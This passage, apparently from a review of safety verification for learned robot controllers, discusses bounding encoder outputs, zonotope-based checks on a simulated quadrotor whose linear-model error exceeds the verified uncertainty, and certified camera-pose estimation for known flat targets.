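But the interface also moves part of the problem into the encoder. The original goal was to bound how far a camera shift can change the action. The verifier now bounds only how far a given change in the 32 numbers can change the action, so the effect of a camera shift on those numbers has to be estimated from samples.

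*From Points to Sets* compresses the 16 state variables of a simulated quadrotor with a hanging load into eight numbers, then checks safety conditions for a zonotope of possible states. Training penalizes the zonotope's size, because without the penalty the sets became too large to be useful. The quadrotor passed safely through a gate in all five test scenarios, but in only one when the controller checked just its best estimate of the state.

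However, the safety proof does not apply to the simulated quadrotor. The proof relies on a linear model that predicts the next eight numbers, and the model's largest error was 2.46, which can change the condition for vertical clearance by about 2.7. The state uncertainty covered by the zonotope changed that condition by at most 0.094, so the verified calculation accounts for the much smaller of the two uncertainties.

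The link between states and images can be proved in a narrow setting. In *Perception with Guarantees*, Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff (2026) calculate every pixel that a flat target of known shape, such as a stop sign or runway markings, could cover when the camera is anywhere in a given set of positions and angles. They then discard the camera positions that could not have produced the actual image. The remaining positions are certain to include the true one if the camera model is correct and the number of wrong pixels stays within a stated limit. They tested the method on real and synthetic images.

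A policy could then use the certified position instead of the image, and a verifier could treat that policy like the state-based ones in earlier sections. This doesn't work for a bowl in a cluttered kitchen, because no formula describes the bowl's shape and surroundings. For a policy like that of Huang and colleagues, a worst-case guarantee would require bounding all the images a shifted camera could produce, and then the image encoder's response to them. None of these studies has computed a useful bound through an encoder of that size.
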